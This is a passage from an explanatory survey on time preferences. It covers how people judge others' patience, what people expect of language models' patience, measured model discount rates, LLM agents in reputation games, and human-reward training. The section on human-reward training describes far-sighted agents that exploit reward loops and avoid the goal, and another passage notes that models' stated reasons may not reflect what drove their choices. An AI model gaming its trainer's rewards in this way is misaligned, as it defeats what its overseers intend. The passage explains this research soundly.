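2. Other people face the same environment, so their experience should have pushed them towards the same rate. Her own attitude is therefore evidence about theirs.
3. Their attitudes are also evidence about the right rate, so she should revise her own when she learns what they are.

Before seeing a stranger choose anything, the observer's best guess about the stranger's attitude is

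first guess = (G × own attitude + E × average inborn attitude) ÷ (G + E)

G is the uncertainty in a person's inborn expectation and E is the unreliability of her experience, both measured as variances. If G and E are equal, an observer's best guess about a stranger's attitude is halfway between her own attitude and the average inborn one. If inborn expectations are very vague, attitudes come almost entirely from experience, and the observer's best guess is that the stranger's attitude is the same as her own.

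After watching the stranger, she should change her own attitude by

λ × (final estimate of the stranger − first guess)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable she thinks inborn expectations and experience are. With very vague inborn expectations, λ is one half, so she should move halfway to where she believes the stranger to be.

The drift towards another person's discount rate is optimal only if the same rate is best for both people. A student with expensive debts may be right to want money sooner than a retired person with savings does, in which case neither has a reason to move towards the other's rate.

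Devaine and Daunizeau tested the model on 56 people, who made 40 choices, predicted 40 choices by a simulated partner, and then faced their original 40 choices again. Each participant did this for delayed money, physical effort and risky bets. The partner had the same attitude as the participant, had a different attitude, or had the same attitude but chose erratically.

Participants clearly showed false consensus. In the first five predictions, they were more accurate about partners who shared their attitude than about those who did not. By the last five, this difference had disappeared. For delay alone, participants' own discount rates explained 36% of the variation in their estimated first guesses about the partner. Participants reached about 90% accuracy by the end, or 93% excluding the erratic partners.

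The evidence for drift was weaker. The gap between a participant's own discount rate and her final estimate of the partner's explained 10% of the variation in how her patience changed. Copying cannot easily explain this, because every partner chose the option with less delay, effort or risk exactly half the time. But across the three tasks, people who started out very sensitive to delay, effort or risk became somewhat less so even when their partner was identical to them. Having a partner who differed from them made no detectable difference for these people, as expected if much of the change came from unusual first measurements.

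The researchers also compared four versions of the model on everyone's complete set of choices. They estimated that the version with both biases best described 58% of people, and that one with false consensus but no drift best described 27%. The model also predicts that drift should be strongest in people with a moderate false-consensus bias. This pattern was barely visible, and reached statistical significance only after the researchers adjusted for age and gender.

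A surprising choice can mean that the partner's k is far from what the observer expected, or that the partner made a slip. An ideal learner who doesn't know how erratic the partner is will give some weight to both explanations. In simulations of the model with 40 choices, such learners accurately judged partners who were moderately unlike the observer, but they underestimated how extreme the most unusual partners were and overestimated how erratic they were.

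People's other preferences drift as well. In the same study, the gap between participant and partner explained 27% of the change for risk but only 6% for effort, so the size of the drift in one preference seems to be a poor guide to its size in another. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, people who learned that someone rejected offers unfairly generous to the recipient began to reject more of these offers themselves.

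### What hesitation reveals

A person's choice shows only whether her discount rate, k, is above or below the value at which the two options would be equally attractive, but the time she takes to choose can suggest how close k is to that value. If she takes £10 today over £15 in 20 days, her k is probably above 0.025. It may be far above if she answered at once, and is probably only slightly above if she hesitated for a long time.

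The drift diffusion model, a standard account of decision times, explains why people choose more slowly when they value two options about equally. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about which option she prefers until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold, which takes longer when her preference is weak. In the study with real partners, people responded more slowly when two delayed rewards were close in value to them, even though everyone had to wait five seconds before answering. Christopher Chabris and colleagues had already used response times to estimate people's discount rates in 2008.

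Experiments on whether ordinary observers use decision time as a cue have studied preferences other than patience. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) showed 415 people videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items in two bowls. For each extra second the choice took, observers inferred a preference nearly 3 points weaker on a 50-point scale. About 10% ignored the timing and always reported the strongest possible preference.

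A second experiment by Gates and colleagues shows why decision times are useful. If someone quickly picks A over B and slowly picks A over C, her choices alone do not show whether she prefers B or C. Observers correctly inferred that she would probably pick C over B, because her slower decision suggested that C was closer to A in value. They relied less on timing when they knew she was being careless.

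In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) tested how much observers can learn from response time without seeing the choice. They recorded 16 people, called dictators, dividing points between themselves and another person. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated how selfish that dictator was. The observers always saw the two options, but the researchers sometimes hid the choice, the response time or both.

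| What observers saw | Correlation of final estimate with dictator's true preference |
|---|---|
| Neither choice nor time | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Time only | 0.41 |
| Choice only | 0.84 |
| Choice and time | 0.84 |

Observers could learn something about how patient someone was from hesitation alone, but they learned nothing more from it once they could see the person's choices. When they saw neither, they relied heavily on their own preferences, much as the false-consensus model predicts.

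Hesitation may be harder to interpret in choices about patience than in choices about selfishness. Two coloured circles can show how selfish a choice is, but comparing £10 today with £15 in 20 days takes some arithmetic. A slow answer could mean that the person is nearly indifferent or that she finds the sum difficult, and an observer would have to see how quickly she responds to other offers to tell which.

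### Learning without a simulated partner

The feedback in the prediction task is the partner's choice, so an attentive bystander could get the same information without making any predictions. Bavard and colleagues' observers learned well by watching choices without predicting them. But bystanders usually don't know what the options were. Someone might see a neighbour's new car without knowing about the savings plan she turned down to buy it, and an observer needs to know both options to work out the dividing value of k.

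In everyday life, people get so few usable observations of someone else's patience that they may never get far beyond relying on their own attitudes, as participants in Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment did in their first five predictions. If so, they would judge people like themselves fairly well and misjudge others without noticing their mistakes.

The simulated partners were also simpler than real people. Their choices were generated by hyperbolic discounting with a fixed k, and were unaffected by deadlines, doubts about payment or difficulty looking ahead. Participants only had to learn the point at which the partner switched between the sooner and the later payment. High accuracy in the prediction task therefore doesn't show that people can tell impatience from distrust.

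An observer can better judge how patient someone is if she can ask questions. She can present hypothetical offers in which payment is guaranteed, and focus on those about which she and the other person might disagree.

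## What people expect of a language model's patience and what models choose

In the experiments on learning about a partner, people saw the partner's choice after each prediction. Someone who hands a decision to a language model may have no past choices to learn from. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied what people expect in that situation by paying 300 people in the United States to predict a model's choices without feedback.

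### Predicting an AI's choice

In January 2025, participants first answered nine questions for themselves about risk, time, sharing and strategy. The question about time offered 150 tokens in 30 days or a larger number in 60 days, with each token worth a tenth of a US cent. Participants named the smallest later payment they would wait for. The researchers then drew a later payment at random from between 150 and 400 tokens. Anyone who had asked for more than the amount drawn got the 150 tokens instead. Participants did best by answering truthfully, because naming a higher number could not raise the payment.

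Participants then predicted how an AI chatbot would answer the same questions on behalf of a human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions but did not know which model it was. A prediction earned 10 cents if it was within 10% of the average answer from GPT-4o. The researchers also put the questions to three other models.

Dividing 150 by an answer gives a discount factor for the month between the two payments.

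| Whose answer | Average later payment (tokens) | Monthly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, for themselves | 300 | 0.50 |
| Participants, predicting the AI | 282 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 224 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 165 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 150 | 1.00 |

People expected the AI to be slightly more patient than they were, and all four models were much more patient than that. He and colleagues measure the error with a score for relative accuracy:

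accuracy = distance from people's average ÷ (distance from people's average + distance from the AI's average)

Both distances are measured from the average prediction. The score is 0 if people predict that the AI will answer just as they do, and 1 if they predict its answer exactly. Here it was 18 ÷ (18 + 107), or 0.145, and for the other eight questions it was between 0.08 and 0.20. The researchers call this overestimate of how closely an AI's choices resemble human ones anthropomorphic projection.

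The study also measured self-projection, the extent to which participants' predictions for the AI followed their own choices. Participants who asked for 100 more tokens for themselves than others did predicted, on average, about 46 more for the AI (a slope of 0.459). Everyone was predicting the same number, so these differences could only add to the errors.

Self-projection can still be reasonable. As in Devaine and Daunizeau's argument about other people, a participant's own taste is some evidence of what people in general want. If she thinks the AI imitates people, her taste is also some evidence of what the AI will choose. Her mistake is then in judging how closely the AI imitates people.

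A follow-up in September 2025 supports this reading. In it, 300 new participants predicted the average answer of the other participants. They relied on their own tastes slightly more than people had when predicting the AI (a slope of 0.568), but their average prediction of 291 tokens was close to the actual 296. Starting from one's own answer works well when the target is the average of similar people.

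Participants always answered for themselves before predicting the AI's answers, so some may have repeated their earlier answer. The researchers checked for this with a question about sharing money that appeared only in the prediction part. People who had been generous in similar questions still predicted a more generous AI. The researchers had no such check for patience, because the experiment had only one question about time.

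People who used AI tools at least two days a week were no more accurate across all the questions than those who used them less, and neither were paying subscribers. Ordinary use may give people little chance to learn, since asking for a recipe or an email reveals nothing about how a model trades money against time.

### When the user lets the model decide

A wrong prediction matters most when someone acts on it. Suppose a user whose answers match the averages lets GPT-4o choose for her, and the later payment is equally likely to be any amount from 150 to 400 tokens. She would not want to wait for less than 300 tokens, but GPT-4o will wait for anything above 175, so it will go against her wishes for half of the offers. She predicted that it would wait only for more than 282 tokens, so she would expect this to happen for only 7% of them.

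He and colleagues model such decisions by setting the user's loss equal to the square of the gap between the action taken and the one she wants. If she notices only 14.5% of the gap, she expects about 2% of the loss.

In this model, improving the AI can make her worse off. Suppose a simple rule of thumb gives her a loss of 1, and studying the details would take too much effort. If the AI's choices miss by 8 units, she thinks they miss by 1.16 and expects a loss of 1.35, so she keeps to her rule. If a new version misses by only 6, she expects a loss of 0.76 and hands over the decision, which raises her actual loss from 1 to 36.

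### How patient models are in money questions

The four models in that experiment are old, and the researchers had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured patience with a more standard 27-question test, in which each question offers a sum now or a larger sum later. They report discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payment loses half its value when it is delayed by 1/k days, which is about 77 days for the people and more than 200 for the models.

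Both studies found models more patient than people, but their estimates of people's patience differ widely. Someone with k = 0.013 would ask for about 192 tokens in the 60-day question, whereas the participants asked for 300.48 on average. No hyperbolic discounter should ask for more than 300, because doubling a delay can at most halve a payment's value, however high k is. At least some participants therefore asked for more than any value of k can explain.

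The small stakes may be partly responsible, because the sooner payment was worth 15 cents and people tend to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. Some participants may also have treated the question as a negotiation and named a high price. The range of permitted answers may have had an effect too, because someone with no clear idea might choose a number near the middle, 275.

GPT-4o's answer of 175 tokens implies a k of about 0.0066, not far above the rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for models. The size of the gap between people and models therefore seems to depend mostly on how researchers question the people. Participants clearly mispredicted the AI's answer to this question, but their error might have been much smaller if the question had used larger sums.

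GPT-4o is also patient only by comparison. If its monthly discount factor of 0.86 held over 12 months, a dollar due in a year would be worth about 16 cents to it today.

### Whether the preference holds still

A single k is useful only if the model discounts in an orderly way. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, varied the extra wait and the extra money, and worked out which combinations made a model equally likely to wait. A person who discounts normally needs more extra money to accept a longer wait, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, needed less as the wait grew.

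No k or γ can produce that pattern, because the required premium rises with the delay under both hyperbolic and exponential discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, although it discounted short delays only weakly. Qwen3-4B was consistent when it chose between a sure payment and a gamble, switching almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average, so consistent choices about risk do not guarantee consistent choices about time.

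Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning before answering strengthened the bias towards the present in a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but made a model with 8 billion more patient.

The wording of the prompt also affects what models choose. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model reported the first choice at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers told the models to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others, then compared the discount factors implied by the models' answers.

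With this method, the two instructions could change the discount factor by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini, which reason before they answer, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Some other models gave the same answer in every trial, which could reflect a firm preference or a stock reply.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini also gave more patient answers in the role of a finance minister and less patient ones in the role of a disaster survivor. These answers suit the characters, but they make it hard to tell how patient the models themselves are. A reported k describes a model in a particular role and will probably change if the role does.

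The deadline test described earlier offers $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. It checks something more basic than patience, because the deadline falls between the two dates and leaves one right answer however patient the model is. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, only frontier models, the most capable at the time, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. They were Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was wrong about half the time, whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000.

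A model could score 100% without comparing any dates if it took the $20,000 whenever a prompt mentioned a deadline. The smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple two-way rule, which failed when the deadlines were longer. It is therefore important for the test to include deadlines of more than ten years, when the larger sum does arrive in time.

The results from small models do not carry over to the frontier models, which passed the deadline test. But passing that test does not show that a model has a stable k. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the money questions with reordered options, new wording, and a wide range of delays. These tests are worth repeating for each new model, because even models from the same family differed.

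### Agents told how patient to be

A researcher can state a discount factor in the prompt instead of measuring the model's own. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where several language-model agents played games in changing pairs. In one game, the two agents in each pair decided simultaneously whether to give up 1 point so that the other would gain 5. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own long-run return with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

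Giving benefits an agent only if it affects how later partners behave. In some versions of the game, agents could post public messages, which the researchers call gossip, about what their partners had done. An agent that refuses to give saves 1 point now. If later partners read about the refusal and stop cooperating, the agent loses 4 points in every later round, a discounted total of 4γ/(1−γ). Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile if γ is at least 0.2.

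This reasoning fails if there is no gossip, because later partners don't learn about the refusal. It also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give anything in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
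|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 49% | 0% |

The columns together show that o4-mini cooperated when there was a future benefit and almost never otherwise, whereas GPT-4o Mini cooperated regardless. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation is therefore not evidence of foresight. An observer who saw only the middle column might conclude that the two models were equally far-sighted.

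Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to long-run incentives, while chat models often cooperate too much. In this game, the evidence that chat models cooperate too much comes largely from GPT-4o Mini. DeepSeek without reasoning never cooperated when it had nothing to gain from it. Reasoning did help DeepSeek cooperate when there was something to gain.

The researchers also varied the γ in the prompt, using a one-way version of the game with the same threshold of 0.2. Cooperation generally rose with γ, most clearly in the reasoning models. A model can therefore plan with a discount factor given in the prompt, which is useful for making an agent more or less patient. The result does not show what discount factor, if any, would describe the model without that instruction.

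### Reasons that a model gives

Language models can explain their choices in writing, which seems quicker than all this testing. Zhu and colleagues collected such explanations from their agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, for example, cooperated after writing that refusing to give would save 1 point now but damage its reputation and lose it more later. This explanation is believable because it fits what the model did in the other versions of the game.

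Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from Google, wrote in one round that it was focused on its long-run discounted reward, and then refused to give. It argued that its action could not lead to later punishment or reward, although the other agents would be able to read gossip about it. The prompt had supplied the long-term aim, so repeating it is not evidence of patience.

The rest of the explanation is more useful because it suggests that the model overlooked a consequence rather than simply caring little about the future. An observer could test this by telling the model that later partners will read the gossip. If the model then cooperates, the oversight probably caused its earlier refusal. If it still refuses, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or the model still doesn't understand the game.

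Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison of reasons and behaviour in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop, and changed the prices, customer ratings and advertising messages to see what affected the choice. They also had GPT-4o read the models' written reasoning and list the factors that seemed to decide each purchase.

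The factors the agents mentioned broadly matched those that affected their choices, but their written reasoning did not clearly show how the factors worked together. In the experiments, many models seemed to look at ratings first and at price mainly when ratings were equal, a rule that was hard to find in what they wrote. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, and 93 points more likely when the two products had the same rating.

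Cherep and colleagues trust the experiments more than the models' explanations, since a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice. The same caution applies when an agent gives reasons that refer to the future. Those reasons are a good source of hypotheses about its time horizon, and the way to test them is to change the delay, the risk or the deadline.

### How many steps a model takes

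In the shopping study, Cherep and colleagues also counted how many actions each agent took before putting a product in the basket, up to a limit of ten. Some models decided quickly, while others went back to products they had already looked at. The researchers call this a difference in "decision horizons". They suggest that the models have fairly similar preferences, and that the bigger difference is how many steps each one takes before it settles on a product.

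Observers can infer very little about an agent's time horizon from these counts. Both products were available immediately, so an impatient agent had no earlier reward to choose. The count doesn't measure planning depth either, because an agent can consider many future steps in its reasoning before it takes a single action.

The instructions make the counts even harder to interpret. The agents were told to visit every tab and avoid unnecessary actions, and were warned that repeating an action would reduce their chance of success. An agent that stopped early may just have been following instructions, and one that kept going back may have failed to note down the price.

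A count of steps would be more informative if observers knew how much effort looking further took and what later benefit it brought. Suppose an agent can buy now, or spend three more steps finding a discount code that is valid only for next month's order. If it reliably searches when next month's saving is large but not when it is small, it is taking the later reward into account. Observers would need to see how the step count changes with the size of the saving to infer this, because the count alone would not be enough.

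### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for a time horizon in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the text or the coming answer from these numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to distinguish short-term from long-term options. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

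They also found that time horizons mentioned in the prompt, from seconds to centuries, formed ordered groups in the activations. Between the user's message and the model's answer, this information turned into a clear division between prompts that would lead to short-term choices and those that would lead to long-term ones.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another and checked whether the choice changed. Several components in the middle and upper layers had a strong effect, especially those in layer 24.

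They also tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations to push it towards long-term or short-term answers. At layer 22, a strong push multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger push made the model's writing worse. Steering worked less well at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate.

This is the same small model that failed the deadline test, even though its activations contained a lot of information about time. Someone who read only the time horizon from the activations could have thought the model was taking the deadline into account.

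A model's activations may still help explain a mistake. If a model ignores a deadline and its activations contain no trace of one, it probably failed to register the date, but if the deadline is clearly present, the failure lies in how the model uses it. Rewriting the prompt might solve the first problem but is less likely to solve the second. So far, though, this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of financial choice, and the same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning is.

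### From money questions to long tasks

Many people who ask about a model's patience want to know how it will behave over a long task. Suppose a coding agent can hide an error with a quick patch or spend twenty more steps finding the cause. An agent that chooses the patch may be impatient, may not have foreseen that the error would return, or may have been about to reach its step limit. A discount rate estimated from questions about money is relevant only to impatience, and it is a rate per day, which does not convert into a rate per step.

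Money questions are also much easier than long tasks in that they state the amounts and dates, so the model only has to compare them. In a long task, the agent usually has to discover that early effort will help later, remember this, and carry out the plan.

These answers may not carry over to other decisions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a stable preference in the investment question until the researchers added a deadline, so its answers did not predict its choices in a slightly different version of the same question. In the gossip games, most models switched between cooperating and refusing while the γ in their instructions stayed the same. Their choices depended heavily on the rules of the game, and a money question would not have captured that dependence.

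Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many steps to future work, and none of the other experiments described here compares a model's answers about money with its behaviour in long tasks. A direct comparison would start by measuring k for a range of models, with the questions worded in several ways to check that each model's answers are stable. The same models would then do tasks in which taking some extra steps early saves more steps later, such as writing automatic tests before making a long series of changes to a program.

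The researchers would vary how long the investment takes to break even. If answers to money questions predict behaviour, models with a lower k should accept investments that take longer to break even. Telling the agents exactly when the savings will arrive would reduce the effect of differences in foresight, and giving them all the same generous step limit would reduce that of deadlines. The comparison would also need many models, because with only ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

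Someone choosing a coding agent today would learn more from giving it a few tasks of this kind than from asking whether it prefers $20 now or $30 next month.

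## What people assume when they watch or train a learning agent

The way an agent interprets its trainer's feedback can affect how far-sighted it becomes. In training by human reward, a person watches an agent act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the agent learns a policy from these presses.

When a person trains an agent by pressing "good" and "bad" keys, the agent's discount factor (γ) determines how it uses the presses. With a γ of 0, it treats each press as a judgment of its last action and repeats whatever earned approval in that situation. With a γ close to 1, it treats presses as rewards to accumulate over time, and may accept a "bad" now to get several "goods" later. The designer sets γ, but the right setting depends on what people mean when they press the keys.

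Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that designers of systems that learn from human reward had all discounted unusually steeply. Most chose a γ between 0 and 0.9, whereas agents with programmed rewards rarely have a γ below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

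### Why a far-sighted agent may avoid the goal

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to walk to a door five steps away, where the run ends, and gives it +1 for every good step. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the walk at 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9. If it can find a loop in which every step earns +1, it values circling forever at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it avoids the door. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit.

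Even a much less generous trainer can create a reward loop. Suppose she gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step away from it. When the agent is one step from the door, it can go in for 1 point, or it can keep stepping back and forward again, earning a point every second step. The loop is worth γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor, which is about 50 for γ = 0.99. Going in is better only if γ is below about 0.62. A myopic agent goes in because it compares only the immediate rewards, 1 point for going in and 0 for stepping back.

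Mild punishment doesn't solve the problem. If the trainer takes away half a point for each backward step, the loop is still worth about 25 points to the agent with γ = 0.99. She could remove the loop by punishing backward steps as heavily as she rewards forward ones, or by giving more than 50 points at the door.

Few people seem inclined to punish that much. Knox and Stone looked at two earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward. These included eight people whose Tetris-playing agents could not clear ten lines a game.

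### Training the same robot with different discount factors

Knox and Stone tested the effect of γ by asking people online to train a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps of 0.8 seconds each. Trainers could press a reward key or a punishment key as often as they liked, and the program credited each press to what the robot had done a fraction of a second earlier. It used the presses to build a model of what the trainer would reward, then planned with that model.

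The researchers randomly gave each trainer a robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After exclusions, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Robots with a higher γ did worse. The group sizes and significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. By the end of training, 35 of the 42 trainers had created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they rewarded. One trainer with a robot at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key worked.

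These groups were small, but a second analysis supports the same conclusion. It used feedback from 19 people who had trained a myopic program to drive a simulated car up a hill. When another program accumulated the same rewards, it performed as badly as possible with all 19 people's feedback at γ = 1 and with 18 people's at γ = 0.99. However, the trainers may have adapted their feedback to the myopic program, which would make this test harder for a far-sighted one.

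### Sending the robot back to the start

Knox and Stone then repeated the maze study with one change. The first version was episodic, meaning reaching the water ended the run and no later reward counted. In the new, continuing version, the robot returned to the start and could keep earning rewards.

In the door example, this change makes finishing worthwhile. An agent that walks five steps to the door and starts again earns +1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 100 at γ = 0.99. Stepping back and forth still earns only about 50.

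The new study had 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots (83%) reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 (70%) at 0.9 and 12 of 23 (52%) at γ = 1. The researchers found no reliable differences among the settings below 1. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* had already reported the result at γ = 0.99 in 2013 and described it as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent from live human reward.

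The two maze studies used different people at different times. A later study allows a fairer comparison because it randomly assigned trainers to the two versions, with γ = 0.99 in both. It also added a pit that the robot had to avoid. Far more robots reached the water ten times in the continuing version (15 trainers) than in the episodic version (16 trainers).

Far-sighted robots also seemed to learn more about the task. Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route to the water for the successfully trained robots from the continuing study. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A myopic robot learns which steps its trainer approves of, so it hasn't learned what to do when those steps become impossible.

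Before the block appeared, an observer could easily have mistaken a successful myopic robot for a far-sighted one. The robot walked 19 steps to the water, but it relied on the trainer's foresight to do so.

An observer can also mistake a far-sighted agent for a short-sighted one. In another experiment, the researchers gave two groups of robots the same γ of 0.99. One group updated its estimates mainly for nearby squares and took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the group that updated every square equally. The researchers suspect that the slower robots kept returning to squares where they had already earned praise, because they still valued distant squares at zero. These robots would have looked short-sighted despite their high γ.

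### What observers miss while an agent learns

People who only watch an agent can misread it too. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people six videos from early, middle and late in the training of two simulated robots. One robot had to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each video, participants described the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning, giving 816 written responses in total.

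*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) re-examines these responses for misunderstandings. It concludes that observers tend to equate visible success with learning, although agents often learn most when they appear to fail. It describes three kinds of mistake, each of which could make a far-sighted learner look short-sighted.

**Mistaking exploration for aimlessness.** Exploring an unknown part of a room takes time now and helps only later, so a far-sighted agent has more reason to do it than a myopic one. Yet some observers said the robot was acting randomly or "not learning here at all". They were partly right about the randomness. When the researchers rebuilt the cleaning task, the program they used initially picked a random action in 10% of its steps. Programmers set this percentage separately from γ, so random steps are not evidence of impatience.

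Observers can overlook gradual progress. One attributed a success to "an accidental movement". The cleaning robot's learning algorithm passes value back only one step per update. The first time the robot reaches the exit, it learns only that the last move was good. On a later visit, the move before that gains some value, and so on. If the exit is 14 steps away, the robot has to reach it at least 14 times before its first move gains any value from the exit. Until then, a robot with γ = 0.95 has no more reason to set off for the exit than one with γ = 0. In simulations of the cleaning task at γ = 0.95, the program's estimates changed a lot before its rewards visibly increased.

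Another observer misjudged the robot's priorities, thinking that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal". The observer also noted that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. In the rebuilt task, the robot lost 1 point for breaking a vase and gained 1 for reaching the exit. A robot can learn about a vase from a single collision, but it needs many runs to learn the way to the exit. Early in training it may therefore respond mostly to what is close by, even if it gives distant rewards almost full weight.

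These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Hilpert and colleagues also found that observers' ratings of how much the robots had learned rose from video to video and broadly followed the robots' actual progress. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last videos. The risk of misjudging an agent is therefore probably greatest early in training. The researchers did not ask observers how patient the robots were, so it is still untested whether someone who sees "no learning" also infers a short time horizon.

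### Do trainers think the agent is myopic?

Trainers give feedback that suits a myopic agent, but they may not believe the agent is myopic. They may just be communicating approval, much as someone says "warmer" in a guessing game without expecting the other player to try to hear the word as often as possible.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compare a learner that tries to maximise reward with one that treats feedback as a sign of whether an action was correct. They point out that the two can learn different things only if the reward-maximiser cares about future feedback. A trainer who believes the learner is myopic can therefore give exactly the same feedback as one who is only signalling approval, so the feedback alone often can't show which kind of trainer gave it.

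Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), also asked trainers what they thought the learner wanted. In their first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The trainers saw 24 separate moves and responded to each with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Afterwards, 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

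Most trainers thought that later praise could make up for earlier scolding, which would not be true of a fully myopic dog. Yet judging by their own answers about what dogs prefer, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would have made it worthwhile for a dog to walk in some loop. Many rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could have earned endless treats by walking back and forth.

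This is good evidence that most trainers did not think the dog had a γ of 0. But they may have thought it had little planning depth. A dog could enjoy four praises after two scoldings without working out that a detour through the garden would lead to the praise.

If trainers doubted only the dog's ability to plan, they should have changed their feedback once they saw it exploit a loop. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further studies, each with 180 people. Some participants trained programs that maximised reward, while others trained programs that used the feedback to infer what the trainer wanted. Both kinds of program learned to stay on the path, but only the ones that inferred the trainer's wishes reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximisers often kept collecting praise on the path, but their trainers did not reduce the rewards for correct steps along the way any more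 than other trainers did.

The researchers conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. That is probably the best explanation, but these trainers may also have misread the agent's behaviour. A trainer who mistakes a loop for confusion or exploration, as the observers of the cleaning robot might have, won't realise that her own praise is causing it.

The robot frog's trainers did seem to adapt, since most of those with a γ of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded. The two findings are compatible, because a robot that goes round in circles makes more wrong moves, and a trainer can punish these while still rewarding every correct one. The instructions compared the task to training a dog and said the reward key "rewards recent behavior", which may also have encouraged people to judge single steps.

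Trainers who think a learner works only for immediate rewards should keep rewarding every step after it succeeds, whereas those who use rewards to tell it what to do can reward it less once it has understood. In a study by Ho and colleagues, 41 people gave gradually smaller rewards to a dog that followed the path perfectly for seven days, though they didn't stop altogether. This fits communication somewhat better, but they may also have been trying to wean the dog off treats.

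A direct test would tell some trainers that the learner considers only the latest press, and others that it plans ahead to collect as much reward as possible. Both groups would also predict whether the learner would turn back from the house to earn more praise. If trainers' feedback depends on their beliefs about the learner's time horizon, those told it plans ahead should give less reward for steps along the path and save most of the reward for reaching the house. If trainers are only communicating approval, both groups should give similar feedback, even when they correctly predict that the learner will turn back.

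## Explanations that show when an agent expects its rewards

The designer of a trained program can display its estimated rewards as well as watch its behaviour. Many programs choose the action with the highest Q-value, which is their estimate of the discounted return from that action. The simplest explanation prints these numbers. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes an explanation of this kind as a baseline in a user study, giving an average Q-value of 9.84 if the agent goes up and 9.66 if it goes down.

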